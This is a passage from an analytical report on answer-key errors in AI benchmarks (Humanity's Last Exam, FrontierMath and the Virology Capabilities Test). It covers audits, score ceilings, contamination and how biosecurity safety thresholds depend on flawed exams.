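The makers responded with their own recheck of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several reviewers examined each set of answers, contributors could defend theirs, and the disagreement rate was about 18%. When the makers instead counted every question that at least one expert disputed, the rate was 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The number of experts who have to object may therefore explain about seven of the eleven points between 18% and 29%.

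The stricter standard of proof has some justification. The makers report several cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the answer key and the others did not. They also say that some questions draw on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily check, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the contributor has seen the experiment, a reviewer's failure to find an error is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

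### A recheck of all 2,500 questions

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole public exam. They work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its language-model team, Qwen. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer key and the contributor's worked solution. Leading AI models then tried the question eight times, and in-house experts decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions, or 27%, without changes.

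When a question was flawed but repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections. AI models generated others, and the in-house experts chose among the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 questions are undecided.

Some answer keys were wrong about basic facts. One question described complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements and asked where in the brain the damage was. The key gave the reticular formation, but the nerve starts in the midbrain. One mathematics key gave a formula that failed even for small values of *n*. Among the revised questions with a faulty answer, 97% of those in biology and medicine and 89% of those in mathematics had answers that were incorrect rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

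Another correction is open to dispute. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what share of the words the target accepts if the same model is used for both. The contributor answered less than 1, because graphics chips run the two steps with slightly different arithmetic. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had watched the system run might prefer the original answer, which reflects the kind of hands-on knowledge that HLE's makers wanted to test. The problem may be that the question didn't specify whether it meant theory or practice.

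Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders ignore, and others fixed notation, so not every revision means that an answer key was wrong. Notation errors accounted for 95% of the faults in the wording of computer science questions.

The models' scores can be used to estimate how many revisions affect grading. Zhai and colleagues report seven models' results before and after correction, both on all the text-only questions and on just those whose wording or answer key changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall. Those gains are consistent if the changed questions make up 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the last two. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions received a change that could affect a score.

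The table compares the checks. The last column shows the maximum score that each check would imply for the questions it covered, if a model never matched a wrong answer key.

| Check | Questions | What counted against a question | Result | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, before release | Sample from all subjects | Expert disagreement after discussion | 15.4% | 85% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Conflicting peer-reviewed evidence | 29% | 71% |
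| Makers' recheck | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews | About 18% | 82% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any change to wording or key (estimated from text-only scores) | About 26% | 74% |

These percentages measure different things. Biology and chemistry make up less than a fifth of HLE, and the *Nature* paper reports that experts disagree more often in health and medicine than elsewhere, so FutureHouse's 29% can't be generalized to the whole exam. HLE's makers count disagreements that remain after discussion, which leaves out errors that nobody noticed and includes some correct answers that reviewers didn't accept. The 26% from *HLE-Verified* includes harmless repairs to wording and leaves out any errors among the 689 undecided questions.

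The auditors' interests differ too. HLE's makers benefit from a low error rate. FutureHouse builds research tools like those it used in its audit, and released its own vetted subset of the questions. Alibaba develops some of the models ranked on HLE, and corrections that make the answer key match models' answers raise every developer's scores.

There is little sign that Alibaba favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points overall, while the others gained between 7.8 and 11.5. However, Qwen3-Max's original scores match those of Claude Opus 4.5 to two decimal places, both overall and on the changed questions, which may be a copying error. If so, Qwen's gain is uncertain.

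### The 689 undecided questions

A question is undecided if the specialists could neither approve nor repair it with confidence. Zhai and colleagues put a question in this group if settling it would take an unusual assumption, an authoritative outside source, or knowledge their experts lacked, or if the experts still disagreed. Each undecided question has a label describing the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

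The number of "uncertain" questions partly reflects the audit's limits. The team concentrated its repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought it could establish the right answer, and assigned questions in fields that are harder to verify to the "uncertain" group. Engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and HLE's "other" category together hold about 550 questions, and most of those that failed the first check ended up in this group. A specialist might be able to settle some of them quickly, as an expert in Palmyrene inscriptions might with the tombstone question.

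The team also left out questions when the evidence was unclear. It reasoned that keeping a flawed question would distort scores, while dropping a good one would only make the test smaller.

For about two-thirds of the physics questions that failed the first check, the experts could not tell whether the worked solution was valid. This result is harder to explain away because Alibaba did have physicists, and people in physics can usually agree on what counts as a right answer.

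The experts mostly had master's degrees or doctorates, worked in independent teams and could consult several leading AI models. Their review took much more effort than the original five-minute one, but they reached no verdict on more than a quarter of HLE. An auditor could ask the contributors, whose names the makers recorded, but the check would then depend on the people whose answers are in doubt.

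A score on these questions is hard to interpret because when a model's answer differs from the key, either one could be wrong. A careful audit can correct an ordinary error in the key, but nobody available to these auditors knew enough to say whether the model or the key was wrong.

### What happened to scores on the corrected questions

Every model did far better after Zhai and colleagues corrected the questions. The last column below is an estimate for the questions whose wording and answer keys stayed the same, assuming that 26% changed.

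| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | about 36% |
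| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | about 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

The corrected questions were easier than the unchanged ones. The difference was tiny for Gemini 3 Pro, but Grok 4.1 correctly answered 43% of the corrected questions and about 24% of the unchanged ones.

The filter arithmetic predicts this. A question got into HLE only if every model's answer was marked wrong, so a sound question had to be hard, but a wrongly keyed one could be easy, like the one about eye movements. Once somebody corrects the key, even a weaker model can often answer an easy question like that.

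The audit's method could also produce this pattern, though. AI models helped identify suspicious answers and proposed some of the corrections. If the experts relied on the models, the corrected answers will match the models' answers more often than they should. The undecided questions also lower the scores in the last column, since some of them must have wrong answer keys. The results are consistent with all of these explanations, but the textbook errors suggest the filter accounts for a good part of the gap.

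The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the ranking of the seven models unchanged. This is what we would expect if none of the models had memorised the wrong answer keys.

Correction had a larger effect on measured overconfidence. On HLE, models state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63% to 28%. Much of what had looked like overconfidence on those questions was justified confidence in answers that an incorrect key had marked wrong.

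Errors in the answer key can't explain the overconfidence of earlier models. In the original tests, GPT-4o answered fewer than 3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. Even if a quarter of the answers in the key were wrong, most of GPT-4o's confident answers would still have been mistakes.

### The top score and the ceiling

In early 2025 the best score on the full set was o1's 8.0%. This score understates o1's ability, because o1 was one of the models used to filter out questions that AI could answer. The models used in the filter scored above zero only because their answers vary between runs and they sometimes guess correctly. The benchmark's creators warned that small changes near zero are therefore weak evidence of progress. But DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filter, did about as badly, scoring 8.5% on the text-only questions.

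Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3% later in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 40.4% in tests by Zhai and colleagues. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

These results aren't directly comparable. Some cover only the text questions, and tools such as web search make the exam easier. HLE's makers removed questions that the weaker search systems of early 2025 could look up, but a 2026 model can find much more. The questions and answers have also been public since the release, so they may be in a model's training data or turn up in its searches.

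The benchmark's makers estimate that 15.4% of its answer keys are disputed. If those keys are all wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, roughly ten points more than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 missed about 645 of the 2,500 questions. If it never matched a disputed key, 385 of those misses (60%) would be due to errors in the key, and its accuracy on the remaining questions would be about 88%.

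If the error rate is instead 26%, as the corrections in *HLE-Verified* suggest, the simple ceiling is 74%, and Fable 5.2 has reached it. But models sometimes match the original answer keys of questions that later needed changes, at a rate of up to 20% in tests by Zhai and colleagues. At 20%, the ceiling would be about 79%, and Fable 5.2's accuracy on the questions that needed no changes would be about 93%.

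Its score is already above 71%, which would be the ceiling if FutureHouse's error rate held for every subject. This doesn't refute FutureHouse's finding, because the audit covered only biology and chemistry, and because a model with web access may repeat some contributors' mistakes, as with the ampule.

Judging by the top score, the answer keys for most of the undecided questions are probably right, or at least match what a strong model would answer. If 26% of HLE needed a relevant change and 689 questions are undecided, about 1,160 remain. Fable 5.2 earned about 1,855 marks. Even if it answered all 1,160 correctly and matched the old key on 20% of the changed questions, it must have matched the key on more than 80% of the undecided ones. Because the model used tools, however, its score can't rule out that it found or remembered the published answers.

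The HLE paper treats a high score as a sign of expert-level performance on this kind of question, but gives no score for human specialists. The exam covers a hundred subjects, so it would have to be taken by a panel of specialists rather than one person. The panel would lose marks for correct answers wherever the answer key is wrong.

The makers expected models to reach what they call the "noise ceiling", and planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to when that happened. There is now also a smaller version, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as refined and updated. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. All require a written answer, and models get no tools, so they can't guess among options or search the web.

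Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the test can still separate models whose scores differ by a moderate amount. The share of the remaining 32% that are the model's own mistakes depends on the error rate in the answer key. HLE-Diamond draws on a collection in which filtering for difficulty had raised the share of wrong answers in the key, and a smaller selection is more accurate only to the extent that someone was able to check those answers.

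## FrontierMath: a mathematics test whose errors were found with AI

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It grew to 350 problems, and Epoch kept all but twelve of them private. In June 2026, after an audit that used AI, Epoch reported errors in 42% of the problems. The errors were this common even though mathematics ought to be the easiest subject in which to write an accurate answer key, since mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether an answer is right.

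### Problems that nobody can guess

The first 300 problems are in three tiers. About 20% are at undergraduate level, 40% at graduate level and 40% at research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In 2025 Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

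*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a test created with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, writers of Olympiad questions and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check against the key, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. The answer also had to be complicated enough that a guess had less than a 1% chance of being right. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who looked at some of the research-level problems, thought that in the near term only a specialist could solve them, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software.

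On each problem, a model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and scores one point or nothing.

Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, a job advert that appears to be for this project, offered $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. Full-time authors also received $2,000 a month, and Epoch expected them to make about $10,000 a month in total. They had to review each other's questions.

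For Tier 4, Epoch AI paid $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. Contributors signed a non-disclosure agreement and discussed the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because e-mails might end up in training data. Thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025 to finish the set. Epoch asked each of them to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, and colleagues would help make it harder for AI. One participant, Ken Ono, posed what he considered a good PhD-level problem and watched o4-mini solve it in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that the model couldn't solve.

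### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Epoch can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many contributing mathematicians didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch needed OpenAI's consent to disclose it publicly, and got that consent only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch later conceded that it should have been more open with contributors.

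OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds the rest to check whether OpenAI's models do better on the material OpenAI has seen.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The difference on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the comparison could miss a modest advantage. The 52% score does rule out wholesale copying, because a model that reproduced OpenAI's copy of the answer key would have scored close to 100% on those 237 problems, even where the key was wrong.

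### From 5% to 42%

Epoch's estimates of the error rate rose in steps. In 2024, mathematicians reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues called this comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. A later article, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), wrongly applies that comparison to the 42% figure. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original estimate at 7%, said Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and assumed 10% as a precaution.

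On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The counts below come from the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| Part | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
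|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The 2024 reviewers must have missed most of the errors in their sample, because an unlucky sample can't explain why their estimate was so low. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the reviewers had noticed every fault, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem in a sample of 20 would have been less than 1 in 3,000. If errors were as common in their sample as in the final set, they caught about one in eight. That figure is rough, because the set grew after 2024 and the two reviews may have counted errors differently. A larger sample would not have helped much, because similar reviewers would have missed the same kind of error.

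Model filtering doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Tier 4 authors earned their reward only if o4-mini failed, which favours problems with wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. For the earlier problems, authors earned more for difficulty, which Epoch judged by set criteria. The error rate was still slightly lower in Tier 4, but Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the difference could easily be chance. Very hard problems are apparently prone to errors even when they aren't selected because a model failed them.

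### Why reviewers missed the errors

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced version 2, calls the errors "small but critical". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some earlier corrections that illustrate this. In January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the grading of one Tier 4 problem. When it regraded the old responses, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. Another Tier 4 problem and a public sample problem had mistakes in their wording. Several models had correctly answered the public problem as misprinted, giving 281,718,171,540.

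The only account of the errors found in the full audit is second-hand. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on version 2, mentions lost minus signs, answers that were off by one, and correct mathematics copied wrongly into the checking program. These are ordinary slips that a reviewer could overlook even if they were as good a mathematician as the author.

Time is part of the reason. The surest way to check an answer is to solve the problem without looking at the author's solution. At one day per problem, checking all 350 this way would take about a year and a half of working days, and no single specialist could solve them all. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that the problems he looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. Reading the author's solution is much faster, but a reader who finds the main argument convincing can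 easily miss a wrong sign near the end.

The protection against guessing made errors harder to notice. A mathematician can often tell that a simple answer is wrong because it has the wrong size or fails in an easy case, but a wrong twelve-digit number is much harder to spot. A small slip anywhere in the calculation produces a different number that looks just as plausible as the right one.

Because FrontierMath was mostly secret, outsiders who might have noticed errors could see only a few of its problems. By contrast, anyone can report a faulty question in Humanity's Last Exam, and Alibaba's team could recheck its whole public set. Even among the few public FrontierMath problems, a reader pointed out that one of the first samples, on a conjecture about prime numbers, contained a formula that made no sense as written, and the problem's author agreed.

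### What the AI review added, and what it left to people

Epoch has published little about how the review worked. Its notices mention AI assistance followed by human checking but don't name the checkers. The commentary on version 2 says GPT-5.5 "reportedly" found many of the errors. An obvious method for such a review is the one Land and Daniel M. used on GPQA, which was to look for questions where strong models gave the same answer but the answer key differed.

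That method would work unusually well on FrontierMath, for the same reason that human review worked badly. On a four-option test, two models that both guess wrong will pick the same wrong option a third of the time, but they will almost never arrive at the same wrong twelve-digit number by luck. If they agree on such a number, either they are right or they have made the same mistake, perhaps by misreading the same ambiguous sentence. Models can also compare the author's written solution with the checking program line by line for hundreds of problems, which would tire a human reviewer.

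Applying the formula for a wrong key to Tiers 1–3 shows that this evidence was available well before the audit. With errors in 43% of the problems, wrong keys outnumber a model's real mistakes once it solves about a quarter of the sound problems. GPT-5 scored 29% in a single run in October 2025. If it never matched a wrong key, it had solved about half of the sound problems, and 60% of its lost marks were due to wrong keys. But the authors had written these problems to be too hard for AI, so a model's wrong answer didn't look suspicious.

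Models may now be better than reviewers at finding errors, but if a model corrects the key by itself, its own mistakes become part of the key. Suppose a model solves 90% of all 350 problems, and the test makers replace the key's answer with the model's wherever the two differ. The model would flag the 147 faulty problems and about 20 sound ones. Its answers would be wrong on those 20 and on about 15 of the faulty ones, so the new key would have about 35 errors, or 10%. The model would score 100% against this key, and a second audit by the same model would not find the remaining errors.

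A human check prevents this, and it is easier than the original review because the checker starts with two answers and two derivations and can look for the step where they differ. A lost minus sign, for example, is quick to find once somebody has pointed to the line. This may be why Epoch could correct the test within a month of its notice.

People also had to decide what to do about each error. When a question doesn't match its answer key, a model can work out what follows from the wording, but the author may have meant something else, so the test makers have to choose between changing the question and changing the key. They removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4 but less than 2% of those in the easier tiers. Epoch AI gives no reasons in its changelog, but some Tier 4 problems may have become trivial once corrected, or nobody may have been able to establish the right answer with enough confidence.

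The final count was 147 problems, more than the roughly 117 that make up about a third of 350, so the human review didn't simply reduce the number of flags. Either the AI review continued after the May notice, the people checking it found additional errors, or Epoch also fixed non-fatal errors.

Some errors could have survived this process. If an author and the models make the same mistake, the answer key matches the models' answers and the error goes unnoticed. The corrected test would then give marks for that mistake, mostly to models like those that did the auditing. If GPT-5.5 did much of the auditing, OpenAI's models might be expected to benefit. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place when version 2 came out, so any such advantage was too small to put an OpenAI model first.

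### Problems that had looked out of reach

The audit changes the meaning of the October 2025 article, in which Epoch AI estimated the share of FrontierMath problems that AI could solve at all. Epoch made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 runs together solved 46%. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. When Epoch added its runs of every other model, the share solved at least once rose to 57%, or 165 problems.

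Epoch guessed that this figure would not exceed 70% however many times the models were rerun. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors in the test, which left about 20% of FrontierMath that the models of the time could not solve.

The actual error rate in Tiers 1–3 was 43%. If the same rate held for the 290 private problems, about 124 were faulty and 166 were sound. Models had already solved 165. The two numbers are this close partly by coincidence, because models' answers sometimes match the key to a faulty problem. But they suggest that by October 2025 the models, taken together, could solve most of the sound problems at least occasionally.

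Epoch AI's figure of 20% for problems that were sound but too hard for the models could still be right. But if 70% of the problems were within reach and 43% were faulty, the models must then have matched the answer key on about three-quarters of the faulty ones. Correcting the errors would therefore have raised scores only slightly, whereas Epoch AI reports that scores went up "across the board". The share of sound problems out of reach was probably well below 20%.

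The errors also cast doubt on one of Epoch's checks. Epoch picked ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none, which seemed to confirm that they were too hard for it. But if models had matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty problems, then 93 of the 125 were faulty, and so were about seven of the ten. GPT-5 may have repeatedly given correct answers to some of them that were marked wrong.

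### The human teams and the old key

Epoch AI had tried to find out how well people do on FrontierMath. On 30 March 2025 it held a competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which it advertised in *FrontierMath competition*. About forty people, a mix of outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists, competed in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not AI.

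Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems, while o4-mini solved 22% (five problems). Together, the teams solved 35% (eight problems), including all five that o4-mini solved. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, and the teams had only a few hours for problems that can take days. Pooling the teams' answers makes up for the missing specialists, but gives the humans up to eight attempts at each problem.

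The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raised the human score to 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. Epoch had doubts about the adjustment because the same method predicted that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%.

All of these scores used the old key. If the 23 problems had the same error rate as the rest of Tiers 1–3, about ten of them were faulty, and the teams together solved eight of the remaining 13. The comparison with o4-mini should still hold because the same key graded both, but comparisons with later models are less reliable. If the teams got no marks for faulty problems, Epoch's adjusted range of 30 to 52% rises to 52 to 91% on the sound ones. Fable 5's later score of 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 is near the top of that range. Marking the teams' original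 answers against the corrected key would give a better estimate.

### Scores after the correction

The table shows selected scores on both versions. In November 2024, none of the six models Epoch tested had solved more than 2% of the problems.

| Model | Date | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1 | 29% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 1 | – | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 | 38% | 19% |
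| GPT-5.4 Pro | early 2026 | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 2 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 | – | 97.6% |

Most of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Fable 5 on Tiers 1–3 could come from the new answer key. The simple ceiling on the old version was 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% corresponds to about 87% on the sound problems, the same as Fable 5's score. GPT-5.4 Pro's real accuracy was lower if it matched some wrong answers in the old key, as it may have. Still, the old version may have had very little room left to measure improvement, even though the leading model scored only 50%.

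The clearest single-model comparison is on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, according to Digital Applied. That is 17 of the 48 private problems in version 1 and 29 or 30 of the 41 in version 2. Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so corrections alone could explain the rise only if GPT-5.5 gained credit on nearly all of them and lost none from the seven problems Epoch removed. Some of the gain probably came from differences between runs.

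Epoch AI describes the models' rankings on the two versions as similar, so the errors did not badly mislead people who used FrontierMath to choose between models. They were a bigger problem for anyone using it to judge how far AI was from research-level mathematics, because the best models' scores should have been nearly twice as high.

Three months later, Tier 4 was nearly solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for that model, consistent with solving 40 of 41 problems, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's access to part of the set can't account for this result. Epoch had withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems and removed at most seven of those, so if it still withholds the others, Astra missed at most one of at least 13 problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also ranks Astra first on its combined index of mathematical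 ability.

By mid-November 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed no further corrections. Given Astra's score, its answers can differ from very few of the answer keys, but the score can't reveal mistakes that Astra and the problem writers share. Either Astra or the key could be wrong on the one remaining problem, and a mathematician might need weeks to find out which.

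## Virology and hacking tests: when a safety decision rests on an exam that AI has passed

AI companies use some expert-written tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs. The major companies share one of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, released it in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, one of the makers of Humanity's Last Exam. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. They include methods with both medical and harmful uses, but leave out openly hazardous material. Virologists who took the test averaged about 22%, and by September 2026 the best models scored nearly 60%.

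### How virologists wrote the test and how they scored

Fifty-seven virologists helped to create the questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an article by people behind the test. Many questions came from obscure problems the virologists had run into in their own experiments. Other virologists reviewed the questions, and the makers aimed for answers that would be hard to find online. A question can have several correct options, and a solver has to select all of them to get the mark.

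For the expert baseline, the test's makers gave virologists questions from their own sub-fields that they had neither written nor reviewed. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that the virologists averaged 22.1% with internet access. Of the first models tested, GPT-4o beat 53% of the virologists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%, and o3 beat 95%.

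The table shows how scores have risen. The 2025 tracker TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* is the source for the first three.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52% | SecureBio |
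| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5 beat every virologist who had taken the test. Of the models that SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

Anthropic's recent models are hard to tell apart on VCT. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 (the testing and safety report published with the model) gives scores of 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. Before an update to the testing software reversed their order, Mythos 5 had scored 56% and Opus 5 had scored 59%. The standard error for 322 questions is about 2.8 points, and Anthropic sensibly treats the differences as meaningless.

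Scores in the high fifties could mean that the models still have a lot of room to improve, or that they are close to the ceiling. On the first version of FrontierMath, the simple ceiling was 57%. Neither SecureBio nor Anthropic gives an error rate for VCT's answer key alongside these scores.

### What a specialist score of 22% can mean

Specialists scored 65% on GPQA's full collection, so 22% looks low for virologists answering questions in their own sub-fields. Part of the explanation is the scoring rule, which gives credit only when every option is judged correctly. If a question has five options and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of judging all five correctly is 0.74⁵, or 22%. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 58% judges about 90% of the options correctly. The virologists may therefore know much more than their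 score suggests.

Specialists averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the images in many of the questions don't seem to explain their low scores. However, the report lists 279 questions in the full test, so it may describe a different version.

Narrow expertise probably affects experts' scores. Someone who has worked on one virus for twenty years may never have seen a fault that another laboratory deals with every month. The test makers tried to allow for this by matching questions to experts' sub-fields, but a specialist may still never have used many of the techniques in their sub-field.

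Some of the questions may also be ones that only their writer could answer. The makers wanted practical knowledge that is hard to look up, and they asked writers to draw on their own experiments, which favours facts that few others know. Not letting people answer questions they had written or reviewed made the baseline fairer, but it couldn't show whether another specialist had any way of working out the answer.

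Finally, some answer keys may be open to dispute, since two laboratories can fix the same fault in different ways. The GPQA paper reports how many specialists admitted a mistake, but AI Frontiers reports no similar count for VCT.

The models' later scores help to separate these explanations. A solver who must select exactly the right combination of options is unlikely to match a wrong key by luck. If Mythos 5.1 never did, at least 58% of the keys are correct. The virologists answered only 22% of the questions correctly, so questions that had correct keys but that they still got wrong must make up at least 36% of the test, or nearly half of their failures. A model that had learned mainly from published text could answer these questions, so they can't have depended on something only their writers knew.

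This reasoning can fail because a model and a question writer can share a mistaken belief, as with the medicine ampule in Humanity's Last Exam. It also doesn't explain the other 42% of the test, where the questions could be hard, be unanswerable or have the wrong answer in the key.

### Why a low score settles more than a high one

Safety testers often use exams like VCT as rule-out tests. They reason that a model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems probably can't guide an amateur through them, so a low score is reassuring. A high score doesn't settle whether the model can, because answering questions about laboratory work is only part of doing it. Ho and Berg describe poor results on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good results as highly ambiguous.

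A hypothetical example shows why failing the exam can be more informative than passing it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could give dangerous help, and that the exam is passed by 95% of models that can give such help and 60% of models that can't. A fail would lower the tester's estimate to 11%, but a pass would raise it only to 61%. As models get better at exams, more of the models that can't give such help will pass too. Once 95% of them do, a pass will leave the estimate at 50%.

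A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on one of VCT's sister tests, which covers especially dangerous human pathogens, so its raw score was a poor measure of its knowledge. Developers therefore often run these tests on a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

Errors in the answer key are also more dangerous here than in an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a company decides that any score below 80% is safe, but 25% of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 75%, and the company would declare it safe. Anthropic reduces this problem on VCT by using the specialists' average, 22.1%, as its level of concern. The specialists were graded with the same key, so any errors lowered both the threshold and the models' scores.

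But the specialists' results also show that a score is a poor measure of practical ability. A model that has never handled a sample scored 58% on a test where virologists who grow and study viruses for a living averaged 22%.

Trials with beginners show a similar gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices took biology tests at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices on tasks in a laboratory. Access to AI raised success across the tasks by an estimated factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may have made no difference or even reduced success. The models dated from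 mid-2025, and newer ones might help more.

Ho and Berg discuss two obstacles that written tests miss: manual skill that people acquire only through practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They don't think either is decisive, because virologists who discuss the risks don't treat manual skill as far more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

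### What developers relied on once models passed

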